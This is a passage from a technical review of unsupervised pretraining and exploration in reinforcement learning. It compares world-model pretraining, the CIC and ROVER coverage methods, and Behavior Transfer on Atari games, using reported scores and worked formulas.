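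Ordinary fine-tuning may also make poor use of what the agent has learned. It copies both the actor and the critic, although both were trained to maximise a reward that no longer applies. Rajeswar and colleagues tested the effect of copying each, using agents that also had a pretrained world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. Copying the critic consistently lowered the final score. Copying the actor helped slightly on the Walker and greatly on the Quadruped, but hurt performance on the Jaco arm.

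Even a critic trained for a more relevant purpose may add little. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) compares critics on six robot manipulation tasks, with agents starting from the same pretrained policy. Agents with a critic pretrained on stored data did no better than those with a randomly initialized one. Eysenbach and colleagues found that copying DIAYN's critic sped up learning, but they fine-tuned the skill that already scored best on the task, and its intrinsic reward was close to the task reward.

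The Jaco result probably depends on where the targets are. Rajeswar and colleagues saw that the pretrained arms often moved far from their starting position, while the targets were usually closer to it. An arm that moves at random stays near the start and finds the target sooner. When they shrank the area that gave a reward, the pretrained actor did even more harm. This explanation fits the steady decline in the table, since an arm that has practised longer may travel further. It also qualifies the usual claim that pretraining helps most when rewards are sparse, because wide exploration helps when a goal is hard to reach by chance but can delay an agent whose goal is nearby.

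The other eight tasks, which use the Walker and Quadruped, are also a weak test of exploration, because their rewards are dense and the agent does not have to search for them. Rajeswar and colleagues let some agents learn the reward function during pretraining, which the benchmark forbids. This made little difference on the Walker and Quadruped but helped on the Jaco arm. Pretraining can still help when rewards are dense, as it did on the Quadruped with Disagreement and RND. A four-legged body is hard to control, and practice at controlling it can help with all four Quadruped tasks. The benchmark therefore measures control and the interpretation of images more than the ability to find a distant goal.

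### More skills, chosen by a short search

Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC) was designed to remove the limit on the number of skills. Each skill is a list of 64 numbers between 0 and 1. One encoder represents skills and another represents transitions from one state to the next. Training makes each transition's representation resemble that of the skill that produced it. The intrinsic reward is a nearest-neighbour distance, as in APT, measured between transition representations.

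When given the task, the agent spends 4,000 steps trying skills whose 64 numbers are all equal, for example all 0.1 or all 0.2. It then fine-tunes the best one for the remaining 96,000 steps. The benchmark's other skill methods also get 4,000 steps to choose a skill.

After 2 million steps of pretraining from state inputs, CIC scored 79% higher than APS, the best earlier skill method, and 18% higher than ProtoRL, the next best method overall. The scores are interquartile means, which leave out the top and bottom quarters of runs, over 10 seeds per task. CIC's zero-shot performance was poor when each skill was represented by fewer than 10 numbers, which supports the view that earlier methods had too few skills.

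CIC's success is weaker evidence for rewarding distinguishable behaviour. In a test on the Walker and Quadruped with 3 seeds, adding the discriminator's output to the reward lowered the average normalised score from 0.78 to 0.62. The skills mattered for learning the representation. Without the training that matched transitions to skills, the policy collapsed and earned almost nothing on the Quadruped's standing task. Laskin and colleagues reported the main comparison only at 2 million steps, so the comparison does not show whether CIC keeps improving with longer pretraining.

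### Keeping a model of the environment

Unlike an actor and critic, a model of the environment's dynamics does not become outdated when the reward changes. Rajeswar and colleagues have the agent train such a world model on everything it sees during pretraining. The agent can then practise without acting in the environment, by using the model to predict the results of actions and learning from the predicted rewards. Their method builds on DreamerV2, an existing algorithm that learns this way.

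Their agent explores with a reward called Latent Bayesian Surprise, which is high when an observation greatly changes its world model's estimate of the current state. For each task, it keeps the world model, discards the critic, and keeps the actor only if the task's reward is dense. Before every action, it plans by simulating several hundred sequences of five actions, estimating the return of each, and searching further around the best ones.

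The table gives average scores from images after 100,000 steps on the task. Plan2Explore is a version of Disagreement for world models.

| Agent | Pretraining | World model | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 17.7% |
| DreamerV2 | No | Yes | 28.2% |
| Disagreement | Yes | No | 39.0% |
| Plan2Explore | Yes | Yes | 76.6% |
| Plan2Explore with selective copying and planning | Yes | Yes | 88.9% |
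| Rajeswar and colleagues' full method | Yes | Yes | 93.6% |

Pretraining adds 21 points without a world model and 48 with one. The better base algorithm explains only part of the final score, since DreamerV2 reaches 28% without pretraining. Rajeswar and colleagues divided their scores by those of a DreamerV2 agent trained for 2 million steps on each task, instead of by the benchmark's usual reference scores. This changes little, because the usual reference scores would give about 95%.

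Direct training would still have been a better use of time for a single task. For all four of a body's tasks, the pretrained agent needs 2.4 million steps, compared with 8 million for direct training. This saves steps if 94% of the reference is good enough, although direct training might also reach that level in fewer than 2 million steps per task.

When Rajeswar and colleagues extended pretraining with a world model to 5 million steps, the overall score improved for all three families of methods. Scores rose mainly in the first 4 million steps, after which two combinations of method and body declined slightly. The researchers also enlarged the replay buffer to hold all 5 million steps, so the model could keep learning from places the policy no longer visited.

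Yuan and colleagues reached 104.0% from state inputs with EUCLID, which also pretrains a dynamics model. The model has several heads, each trained on data from a different exploring policy. The agent tests the heads on the new task, keeps the one with the best zero-shot performance, and uses it to plan. Yuan and colleagues report that longer pretraining steadily improves the result. The reference agent used DDPG, which neither learns a model nor plans, so a score above 100% does not mean that pretraining beats direct training in general.

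Both approaches benefit when the dynamics stay the same between pretraining and the task, so Rajeswar and colleagues also fine-tuned their agents on bodies with delayed actions, added noise and altered limb lengths. Pretraining on the unaltered body still gave better results than training from scratch for 100,000 steps. On the Quadruped with mild or moderate changes, it also beat 1 million steps of direct training.

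### Results from 2025 and 2026

Scores from recent work on the benchmark are not all comparable. *SEMDICE* keeps the original twelve tasks. Its single policy reached higher state entropy than the benchmark's earlier methods on all three bodies, and adapted to tasks faster than the prediction-error and state-entropy methods. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a fourth body, the half cheetah, and measures zero-shot performance after training on stored images, so its results provide little evidence about fine-tuning.

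*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It combined 24 intrinsic rewards with DreamerV3, a newer world-model algorithm, and with two variants of it. Prediction-error methods did best as a group, and skill methods again did poorly from images. Simple rewards often matched elaborate ones. Across nine settings, the average gain was 17.7% for plain prediction error and 12.8% for ICM. ProtoRL gained 25.8%, while a version of APT lost 1.7%, which is further evidence that nearest-neighbour rewards depend on a good representation.

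The hardest test was Craftax, a game in which the agent gathers materials and crafts tools, and some achievements depend on earlier ones. The best method was Never Give Up, which multiplies RND's measure of novelty by a second one that compares each state with others from the same episode. After 5 million steps of exploration and 500,000 steps on the task, the pretrained agent scored 15.8. An agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 after 500,000 steps and needed about 3.1 million steps to match the pretrained agent.

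The saving is therefore about 2.6 million steps per task, so two tasks of this kind would make up for the steps spent on pretraining. But the pretrained agent kept its stored experience and began by training a new reward predictor on it. This requires task rewards for the steps it took while exploring, so the agent had far more reward information than the 500,000 steps alone would provide. A fairer comparison would withhold those rewards until the task began.

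Keller and colleagues fixed the length of exploration at 1 million steps for the simulated bodies and 5 million for Craftax, so they did not test whether exploring longer helps. They varied how long the agent practised the task in imagination, with the world model frozen, before it returned to the environment. On the Walker, more practice improved both the initial score and later learning. In Craftax, increasing practice from 5,000 to 50,000 updates raised the initial score but slowed later learning, and 500,000 updates slowed it much more. They suggest that the world model predicted familiar situations well but not the steps needed for further progress, so the policy became fixed on what it could already do.

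Longer pretraining now helps fairly reliably on the benchmark's own bodies if the agent keeps its world model but does not copy over all the other pretrained parts. In Craftax, a policy that performed better inside the world model was a worse starting point for learning in the game itself.

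## Finding every state without continuing to visit them

An agent can explore a whole environment during pretraining and still end up with a policy that visits only one part of it. Pratticò and colleagues showed this in the Middle Room, a grid of 129 cells where narrow corridors lead from a central room to several others. They pretrained agents with RND, APT, CIC, State Marginal Matching (SMM) and the mixture method of Hazan and colleagues, then ran 50 episodes with a saved copy of each policy. Several agents had visited many regions during pretraining, but their saved policies often went to only one region at a time.

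An agent that will learn from stored data benefits from discovery, which means having reached the relevant states at some point. Fine-tuning starts from the final policy, so it depends on retained coverage, the states that policy still visits. Researchers sometimes measure discovery and sometimes retained coverage. In the METRA experiments, Park and colleagues compared skill methods by the places their current policies reached. They compared METRA with exploration methods by the places each agent had visited at any time in training, because they considered this fairer to methods that explore different places at different times.

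### Why the reward keeps moving

A simple novelty reward is 1/√*n* for a state the agent has visited *n* times. Suppose an agent has visited each state in a west room 100 times and each state in an east room once. A west state gives a reward of 0.1 and an east state gives 1, so the best policy is to go east. After 400 visits to each east state, the reward there is 0.05, half the reward in the west, so the best policy is to go west. The agent may go back and forth indefinitely. Its total visits to the two rooms stay roughly balanced, but its policy at any moment favours one room.

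Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, point out that the agent cannot observe the visit counts that change its reward. They add the counts to its input, which makes the reward a fixed function of what the agent observes. The resulting policy needs those counts whenever it runs.

With prediction-error methods such as RND, the reward for a familiar place can even increase. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (Hwang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) describes how the prediction network may forget places it has stopped training on, so its error there rises again. The agent may also forget how to return to a distant area once the reward there has run out. *First return, then explore* (2020) notes that letting the reward grow back would not solve this, since the same cycle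 could repeat endlessly.

In *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019) trained an agent in a small grid, and it swung between the left and right halves. Their method, SMM, therefore keeps the policies from every round and picks one at random for each episode. In a test of how quickly agents could find unknown goals, SMM needed a quarter as many episodes as ICM to reach the same success rate. Without the old policies, it did about as well as ICM. This is direct evidence that continuing to cover earlier states helps with later tasks, although fine-tuning needs a single policy.

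*Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers another explanation for the gap. In its maze experiments, the final policies of RND, DIAYN and a third method also failed to cover all the states in their replay buffers. The paper attributes this to policy networks too simple to reproduce such varied behaviour, and its own more flexible policy covered more. Overly simple networks cannot be the main cause in the Middle Room, because the agent there observes which cell it is in and has only four actions, so even a simple network can represent any memoryless policy.

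### Penalising repeated visits

Pratticò and colleagues designed ROVER to find one memoryless policy with an even occupancy. An encoder turns each state into a vector φ(*s*), and the average of these vectors, weighted by occupancy, represents the policy as a whole. ROVER minimises the squared length of this average:

J = ‖Σ d(s) φ(s)‖².

If the number of states is finite, each can have its own vector of length 1, at right angles to all the others. J is then the sum of the squared occupancies, Σ d(*s*)². This is the probability that two independent runs of the policy, each stopping at a random time, stop in the same state. The inverse, 1/J, can be read as the number of evenly visited states that would give the same J.

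| Occupancy of four states | Sum of squares | Equivalent number of states | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 0.94 |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 1.18 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 0.33 | 3 | 1.10 |

Minimising J is equivalent to matching a uniform distribution. With *N* states, the squared distance between an occupancy and the uniform distribution is

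Σ (d(s) − 1/N)² = Σ d(s)² − 2/N + 1/N = Σ d(s)² − 1/N,

because the occupancies add up to 1. For the second row of the table, this is 0.52 − 0.25 = 0.27. Since 1/*N* is the same for every policy, the agent can leave it out, and it never needs to know how many states exist.

Uniform visits are best by both J and entropy, but the two measures can rank policies differently when the environment makes uniform visits impossible, as in the last two rows. The policy that never visits the fourth state has the lower, and therefore better, J, while the policy that visits every state has the higher entropy. If a later task's only reward were in the fourth state, the policy with the lower J would never receive it.

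ROVER's training signal also changes as the policy changes. A small increase in d(*s*) raises J at a rate of 2d(*s*), which acts as a penalty on the states the policy visits most. Unlike a visit count, this penalty depends only on the current policy. If an update makes the agent spend less time in the west room, the penalty there falls immediately, so later updates push less strongly towards leaving the room altogether.

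When the agent observes images, the encoder gives similar states similar vectors. Suppose two of three states have identical vectors and the third is at right angles to them. Visiting each state a third of the time gives J = (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.56, while spending half the time in the third state lowers J to 0.50. ROVER therefore spreads visits evenly across the encoder's representation, as nearest-neighbour methods do. The encoder also changes during pretraining, so part of ROVER's objective still changes too.

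### Predicting where a policy will go

Reducing J requires predicting how a change in the agent's policy would affect its occupancy. ROVER does this with a transition model, which it rebuilds in every round of pretraining. The agent first acts with its current policy and stores the transitions. ROVER then trains the encoder so that a linear prediction from the current state and action is more similar to the next state's vector than to the vectors of other states in the batch. It then fits the transition model by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights.

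Let *M* be the matrix that moves a distribution over states forward by one step under a given policy, and let ν be the distribution at the start. The occupancy is then

d = (1 − γ)(ν + γMν + γ²M²ν + …) = (1 − γ)(I − γM)⁻¹ν.

The inverse adds up infinitely many future steps at once, so the agent can evaluate a new policy without running it. For example, suppose the agent starts in room A and leaves for room B with probability *p* at each step, never to return. The formula gives d(A) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − p)). At γ = 0.99, occupancy is equal in the two rooms if *p* = 1/99. If the agent always left at the first step, its occupancy of room A would be 0.01.

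The formula also shows how each action in each state affects J. In every round, ROVER begins with equal probabilities for all actions. It repeatedly calculates these effects, adds them to a running total *C*(*s*, *a*), and sets

π(a|s) ∝ exp(−η C(s, a)),

where η controls the size of each update. Actions that lead to overvisited places become less likely. After a fixed number of updates, the agent uses the resulting policy to collect more data.

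*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) also avoids running each candidate policy. Its method maximises the entropy of the states a policy visits in the long run, which it calculates from the leading eigenvectors of a transition matrix. The experiments use deterministic gridworlds.

### The sink state

The transition model has no basis for predicting what happens where the agent has no data. Ridge regression predicts a vector close to zero there, which adds almost nothing to J. Entering an unknown area would therefore appear to make the agent's occupancy vanish, so the policy that minimised J would go there as quickly as possible.

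ROVER adds a virtual sink state to the model. When the data do not support a prediction, the model sends the missing probability to the sink, where it stays. The sink's vector has length ε and is orthogonal to the vectors of all real states. If a share *m* of the agent's occupancy is in the sink, the sink adds ε²*m*² to J.

The value of ε determines how much the agent explores. Suppose it can divide its time freely between *N* known states, visited evenly, and the unknown. Then

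J = (1 − m)²/N + ε²m²,

which is lowest at *m* = 1/(1 + *N*ε²). With four known states and ε = 1, the best share for the unknown is 20%, as if it were a fifth state. With ε = 3 it is under 3%, so the agent stays mostly in familiar places. With ε = 0 it is 100%, and the agent abandons everything it knows.

Pratticò and colleagues made their test of the sink deliberately harsh by fitting the model only to the most recent batch of data. Without the sink, the agent forgot rooms it had already visited and kept rediscovering the first few. Adding the sink let it reach new rooms while still visiting the old ones. A normal replay buffer makes forgetting less abrupt, so the sink may matter less in ordinary use.

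### Coverage in grids

Pratticò and colleagues then counted the steps each method needed to visit every state in two grids, a row of five rooms with 109 states and a maze with 108. ROVER needed substantially fewer than the other methods, whether the agent observed its exact state or an image. When the researchers discarded the data and restarted the count with ROVER's final policy, it covered each grid in roughly a tenth as many steps as before, so the policy had retained what the agent learned about getting around.

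### A random policy in the U-Maze

The U-Maze is a harder test in one respect, because position and velocity are continuous. At each step, the agent applies one of four forces to push a ball through a U-shaped passage. Pratticò and colleagues pretrained each method for 250,000 steps and then ran 50 episodes with the final policy. They divided the passage into a grid and counted the cells the ball entered at least once. Each method had nine training runs, three from each of three starting positions. The table gives the average percentage of cells visited, with standard deviations.

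| Method | Image input | State input |
|---|---|---|
| ROVER | 81.3 ± 6.3 | 83.2 ± 4.6 |
| Random policy | 75.9 ± 12.2 | 75.9 ± 12.2 |
| APT | 65.0 ± 27.8 | 65.3 ± 11.8 |
| SMM | 25.2 ± 14.4 | 60.1 ± 18.9 |
| RND | 23.6 ± 12.3 | 47.7 ± 18.1 |
| CIC | 20.5 ± 10.6 | 82.0 ± 7.2 |
| Mixture method of Hazan and colleagues | 17.5 ± 11.7 | 19.9 ± 12.1 |

A policy that chose actions at random had greater coverage than each of the five earlier methods with image input, and than four of them with state input. In those cases, 250,000 steps of pretraining produced a policy with less coverage than no pretraining.

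A random policy covers this maze well partly because the maze is easy to explore. According to the Farama Foundation's *Point Maze* documentation, the standard map has only seven open squares, and each action applies a force to the ball. The ball can keep rolling after a push, so random pushes can carry it a long way. Random movement eventually reaches every part of larger mazes too. In *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026), a random walk of 100,000 steps passed through each cell of the largest maze about 73 times. A random policy would do far worse in an environment like the combination lock, where one wrong action undoes all progress.

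The measure also favours random behaviour because it pools 50 episodes. Random episodes take different paths, while a policy that has learned to head for one region takes much the same path each time.

Testing only the final policy is appropriate if the agent will fine-tune it. But SMM and the method of Hazan and colleagues rely on a mixture of policies from different rounds, so their low scores are weak evidence of how much those mixtures would cover. Sampling from RND's earlier policies too would have shown how much coverage RND lost by keeping only the last one.

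ROVER has only a small advantage over the random policy, 5.4 percentage points with image input and 7.3 with state input. If the nine runs are independent, the standard errors are about 4.6 and 4.3 points, so neither difference is conclusive. Much of the random policy's variation probably comes from the three starting positions, so comparing the methods separately for each one would be more informative. With state input, ROVER and CIC are too close to rank.

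ROVER also had some advantage with state input. Pratticò and colleagues calculated J from the ball's position alone, which is what the test measures. A method that also explores unusual velocities has more states to cover.

ROVER optimises how evenly a policy visits cells, which a count of visited cells does not measure. In an experiment in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024), the method of Hazan and colleagues reached about half as many states as a competing method but had higher entropy. In the U-Maze, a cell counts as covered even if the ball enters it only once in 50 episodes, but an agent would rarely receive any reward in a later task with a goal there.

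### Fine-tuning from ROVER's policy

The fine-tuning tests took place in the grids, where the agent received a penalty of 1 per step until it reached the goal. In a grid with two connected rooms, Pratticò and colleagues fine-tuned policies pretrained with ROVER, RND, SMM, APT and CIC, and also trained an agent from scratch. All the agents used a version of DDPG for discrete actions and observed their exact state. Averaged over 5 runs, ROVER's policy learned faster than the others and reached a better score within the allotted steps.

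The benefit grew with the distance to the goal. In the row of five rooms, agents trained from scratch learned much more slowly when the goal was further away, while the distance made little difference to agents that started from ROVER's policy. These agents also received their exact state and had no images to interpret, so the benefit probably came from the policy itself.

When agents learned from images, starting from ROVER's networks sped up learning with both DDPG and soft actor-critic. DDPG trained from scratch made no progress when the goal was in the second of two rooms, which Pratticò and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning an encoder and the task at the same time. They transferred the encoder together with the policy, so these tests do not show how much of the benefit came from coverage.

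Pratticò and colleagues do not report how many tasks it takes for pretraining to save more steps than it uses, but their results allow a rough estimate. In the five-room grid, pretraining took about 7,800 steps. After 50,000 steps from scratch, DDPG averaged −221 on a goal in the last room, where −300 is failure and the best agents scored −26. Two successes and five failures in the seven runs would give this average. If a pretrained agent can reliably learn to reach that goal in fewer than 42,200 rewarded steps, pretraining makes up for its own steps on the first task. For a goal in the second room, all seven agents trained from scratch found a route as short as the best agents' within 50,000 steps. Pretraining can save fewer steps there, so it may take several such tasks to make up for the steps it used.

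Pratticò and colleagues built the grids to expose policies that swing between regions. The grids are a good test of whether ROVER prevents this swinging, but they don't measure how often it limits pretraining elsewhere. The largest grid had 153 states, and Pratticò and colleagues expect larger environments to need more efficient sampling and better representations. Inverting the full matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of stored transitions, so ROVER already uses an approximation based on a sample of them. ROVER's policy update also needs a finite list of actions, but the robots in Laskin and colleagues' benchmark choose continuous forces.

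## Using the pretrained policy as a guide on Atari games

Fine-tuning changes the pretrained policy as soon as the agent begins learning the task, so the agent can lose useful behaviour before it finds any reward. In *Coverage as a Principle for Discovering Transferable Behavior in Reinforcement Learning*, Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021) instead froze the pretrained policy and let a new agent, which started from random weights, use it as a guide on Atari video games. A revised version of the paper later appeared as *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, in which the method is called Behavior Transfer. Campos had also led the work on EDL, which found that earlier skill-learning methods explored too little of the environment.

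### A novelty reward that starts again every episode

A useful guide policy should cover much of the game in a single episode and keep doing so once the game is familiar. Campos and colleagues pretrained theirs with the reward from *Never Give Up* (NGU), by Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020). This reward multiplies two measures of novelty, one for the current episode and one for the whole of training.

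For the episode measure, an encoder *f* learns to represent each screen by predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive screens. Things the agent cannot influence, such as flickering colours, are no help with this prediction, so the encoder tends to leave them out. The agent stores every representation in a memory and compares the current one with its nearest neighbours there:

episodic reward = 1 / (√(Σ K(f(s), fᵢ)) + 0.001).

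The similarity K is 1 for an identical state and about 0.001 for a neighbour at the typical distance, so the sum approximately counts visits, and the reward resembles the novelty reward 1/√*n* for *n* visits. If the agent compares each state with ten neighbours, all at the typical distance, the reward is about 9.9. It falls to about 1 if one neighbour is identical, and to 0.32 if all ten are.

The memory is emptied at the start of each episode, so a room the agent has entered in thousands of earlier episodes gives as much episodic reward as a new one. This part of the reward therefore does not fade as training goes on.

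The other measure multiplies the episodic reward by a factor between 1 and 5, based on RND's prediction error. States that are rare across all of training get a higher factor. As they become familiar, the factor falls to 1, which leaves the episodic reward unchanged.

Since the reward depends on where the agent has already been in the episode, the policy needs a memory too, so Badia and colleagues used a network with a recurrent layer. They tested it in randomly generated mazes of 21 by 21 cells, where every piece of wall changed colour at every step. Without any task reward, the agent learned to follow each branch to its end and then go back to an unexplored one. Agents trained with RND, or with an untrained encoder, did not explore this way. The changing colours made every screen look new, so these agents could collect reward by moving back and forth between two cells.

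A novelty reward that never fades can also interfere with a task. When Badia and colleagues trained one policy on the sum of the game score and the NGU reward, it averaged −9.4 at Pong, where the maximum is 21. To fix this, they trained 32 policies in one network, each weighting novelty differently, and played with the one that ignored it. This raised the Pong score to 19.6, but the agent scored 533 on Breakout, compared with 838 for a similar agent without the novelty reward. Badia and colleagues suspect that the shared network still caused some interference. Behavior Transfer avoids this by using novelty only in pretraining and giving the task its own network.

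Later work still combines rewards on two time scales. In *ELEMENT* (2024), the lifelong reward is a state's distance from its nearest neighbours, and the episodic reward is the average state entropy of the episodes that include the state.

### Two uses for a frozen policy

When the task reward arrives, the agent starts training a new network that estimates the value of each action. Atari games have up to 18 actions. Behavior Transfer adds one more, which means "do whatever the pretrained policy would do here". At each step, the agent chooses as follows:

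1. If the pretrained policy is in the middle of a stretch of control, it chooses the action.
2. Otherwise, a new stretch begins with a small probability, and the agent draws its length at random.
3. If no stretch begins, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, which may be the extra one. Occasionally it picks an action at random.

The stretches are for exploration, since a single random action rarely takes the agent anywhere new, while 50 consecutive actions from a policy trained to travel may take it through several rooms. The extra action lets the agent follow the pretrained policy for one step at a time, wherever that policy is good at the task. This action remains available after training, so the finished agent may still depend on the frozen network.

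Both uses produce transitions from which the new network can learn. Whenever the pretrained policy acts, the agent stores the transition twice, once under the extra action and once under the game action that the policy chose. If the policy moved left and the agent then scored, the estimates for "left" and for the extra action both rise. When the agent picks at random among the 19 options, the policy's preferred move is slightly more likely than any other move, because the agent can choose it either directly or through the extra action.

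The length of a stretch follows a Zeta distribution with exponent 2, so the probability of length *n* is proportional to 1/*n*². About 61% of stretches last one step, 6% last ten or more, and 0.6% last 100 or more. But if the end of the episode caps every stretch at 1,000 steps, stretches of ten or more account for two-thirds of all the steps under the pretrained policy's control.

At the start of each episode, the agent also draws the probability of beginning a stretch, which is at most 0.1. With the same cut-off, the pretrained policy would control about 36% of steps at a probability of 0.1 and 5% at 0.01. These probabilities do not decrease as the agent learns.

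### Results on 57 games

Campos and colleagues pretrained a policy on each of 57 games for 16 billion frames, or more than eight years of play at 60 frames per second. They then trained a new agent on the game score for 5 billion frames, with three random seeds. All the agents used R2D2, an algorithm that learns from 256 copies of the game at once.

One baseline explored by taking single random actions. Another, εz-greedy, repeated a random action for a random number of steps. Comparing the pretrained policy with εz-greedy helps to show how much of the benefit comes from the policy itself and how much from keeping to one choice for longer. Eysenbach and colleagues' experiments with DIAYN could not separate these two effects.

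The table gives median scores, where 0% is random play and 100% is human level. The six hard-exploration games are those where random actions rarely lead to any reward.

| Agent | Six hard games, 1 billion frames | Six hard games, 5 billion | All 57 games, 1 billion | All 57 games, 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single random actions | 31% | 33% | 230% | 487% |
| Repeated random actions | 43% | 104% | 205% | 439% |
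| Behavior Transfer | 101% | 191% | 273% | 562% |

On the hard games, Behavior Transfer needed 1 billion rewarded frames to perform about as well as the better baseline did with 5 billion. If it saves 4 billion frames per task, an agent would have to learn four such tasks in the same game to make up for the 16 billion frames of pretraining. Campos and colleagues did not tune the length of pretraining and think less would be enough. The saving may be smaller than it appears, because the baseline with repeated actions did worse than in its original publication, which used colour images and a larger network.

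Results on individual games are more mixed than the median over all 57 suggests. In 31 of the games, Behavior Transfer had a lower average score after 5 billion frames than the agent with single random actions. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds, but some are large. On James Bond, for example, Behavior Transfer scored 1,485, compared with 6,056 for the other agent.

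The pretrained policy did not help in every game, even among the six hard ones. The last column below shows the results when Campos and colleagues pretrained the policy with RND instead of NGU.

| Game | Single random actions | Repeated random actions | Behavior Transfer, NGU policy | Behavior Transfer, RND policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,478 | 1,468 | 12,087 | 6,267 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,834 | 2,111 | 1,910 |
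| Gravitar | 6,123 | 5,799 | 8,374 | 7,429 |
| Solaris | 17,741 | 16,128 | 24,367 | 18,727 |
| Private Eye | 23,592 | 50,771 | 40,436 | 40,481 |
| Pitfall | 0 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The NGU policy was the better guide on four of these games, and the difference was greatest on Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must cross many rooms to score highly. No agent scored points on Pitfall. Badia and colleagues' original agent had averaged 8,400 there, but it trained on the game score and novelty together for 35 billion frames.

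To find out how much each use of the pretrained policy contributed, Campos and colleagues removed them one at a time on 12 games.

| Agent | Median score on 12 games |
|---|---|
| Single random actions | 197% |
| Fine-tuning the pretrained policy | 266% |
| Stretches of control only | 224% |
| Extra action only | 225% |
| Both | 363% |

The game scores in the revised paper give similar medians, about 360% for the full method and 196% for the agent without the pretrained policy. Fine-tuning did better than either half of Behavior Transfer alone, so Behavior Transfer's advantage over fine-tuning comes from combining the two halves.

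The median over 12 games is the average of the two middle scores, which for the full method are Tennis and Frostbite. On Frostbite, the score rose from about 9,300 to 17,900 with both components, but only to 10,700 with the extra action alone and not at all with the stretches alone. On Tennis, the full method won in all three runs. The other agents' average scores are consistent with losing at least one run in three, so three seeds are too few to be sure of a difference. The stretches alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement on Space Invaders, from 3,617 to over 30,000, but they also caused most of the drop in score on James Bond.

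Longer pretraining made the guide more useful on Montezuma's Revenge. Campos and colleagues compared four lengths, from 1.3 to 8.9 billion steps, and the score after task learning rose dramatically with length. The increase did not match changes in the pretrained policy's own score, which suggests that the policy helped the agent explore. On Pong, the length made no difference to the final score. An agent without pretraining already reaches 20.9 out of 21, which leaves almost no room for improvement, although pretraining might still affect how quickly the agent reaches that score.

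### Changing what the game rewards

Game designers often reward players for reaching new places, so a policy that seeks novelty may score well by coincidence. The NGU policies never received the game score, yet they reached a median of 83% of human level over the 57 games and beat random play on 52. An agent pretrained with a constant reward per step reached only 3%, so staying alive longer does not by itself explain the NGU result. An Atari version of DIAYN with 50 skills did slightly worse than random play.

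Campos and colleagues therefore changed the rewards in two games. In Ms Pacman, the agent scored only for eating ghosts. In a harder version, it also lost 10 points for every dot it ate, although it has to eat dots to get around the maze. In Hero, the agent scored 1,000 points for each miner it rescued, and in the harder version it lost 300 for each wall it blew up on the way. They used the same pretrained policy for all three tasks in each game.

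| Task | Pretrained policy alone | Single random actions | Repeated random actions | Fine-tuning | Behavior Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman, original | 1,360 | 11,407 | 8,099 | 8,359 | 10,984 |
| Ghosts only | 146 | 8,375 | 4,322 | 8,356 | 8,789 |
| Ghosts, with a penalty for dots | −898 | 2,836 | 4,018 | 1,891 | 7,868 |
| Hero, original | 9,298 | 43,762 | 39,018 | 46,848 | 42,675 |
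| Miners only | 1,351 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,665 |
| Miners, with a penalty for walls | −1,473 | 2,677 | 2,155 | 700 | 3,547 |

Behavior Transfer was clearly best on three of the six tasks, including both tasks with penalties, where the pretrained policy itself scored below zero. The policy can therefore be a good guide even when seeking novelty doesn't match the goal of scoring well. Behavior Transfer gave no advantage on either of the original games.

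With a penalty, an exploring agent first learns that exploring loses points. In all three runs, the fine-tuned agent scored exactly 700 on the harder Hero task, the score it would get for blowing up one wall and rescuing one miner. Campos and colleagues explain that an agent being fine-tuned quickly abandons exploratory behaviour that is penalised early on. The frozen policy cannot change, so it keeps taking the agent past the penalties during the stretches when it is in control.

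However, the altered tasks still reward an agent for moving around. Ms Pacman has to chase ghosts through the maze, and the miners are deep underground. The experiment shows that the pretrained policy can help even when its own score is poor, but a task that required the agent to stay in a small area would be a harder test.

### Copying weights without the final layers

An agent can also copy the frozen policy's weights while using it as a guide. The network has an encoder for the screen, a recurrent layer, and a few final layers that compute a value for each action. Campos and colleagues compared copying all the weights with copying all except those of the final layers, which then started from random weights. The second column gives the number of games in which the average score was higher than with random weights and no guide.

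| Starting weights | Games improved, out of 57 | Montezuma's Revenge | Seaquest | Frostbite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 1,478 | 188,772 | 9,287 |
| All pretrained | 29 | 2,500 | 31,735 | 10,308 |
| Pretrained except final layers | 42 | 2,666 | 629,817 | 161,595 |
| Random, with Behavior Transfer | 26 | 12,087 | 86,606 | 17,692 |
| Pretrained except final layers, with Behavior Transfer | 32 | 12,714 | 259,408 | 20,847 |

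Copying the pretrained network without its final layers gave a higher score than copying all of it in 44 of the 57 games, probably because the final layers store a different kind of knowledge from the rest. The encoder and recurrent layer describe what is happening in the game, which is useful for any task. The final layers estimate how much novelty each action will bring. An agent that copies them starts with confident estimates of the wrong quantity and has to unlearn them. While it does so, the large errors also change the encoder and recurrent layer. Rajeswar and colleagues found something similar on simulated robots, where copying the critic consistently lowered the final score.

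On Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that started with a copy of all the pretrained weights reached 2,500 points, compared with 12,087 for one that started from random weights and kept the pretrained policy frozen as a guide. The first agent started out behaving like the pretrained policy, but this apparent advantage helped little.

The results also suggest that a guide is more useful in games where random actions rarely find a reward. For agents that had copied everything except the final layers, adding Behavior Transfer raised the average score in 22 games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Venture, Gravitar and Private Eye, but lowered it in 35. Where random actions soon find a reward, a good encoder may be all the agent needs from pretraining, and following the guide takes up time it could spend practising the task.

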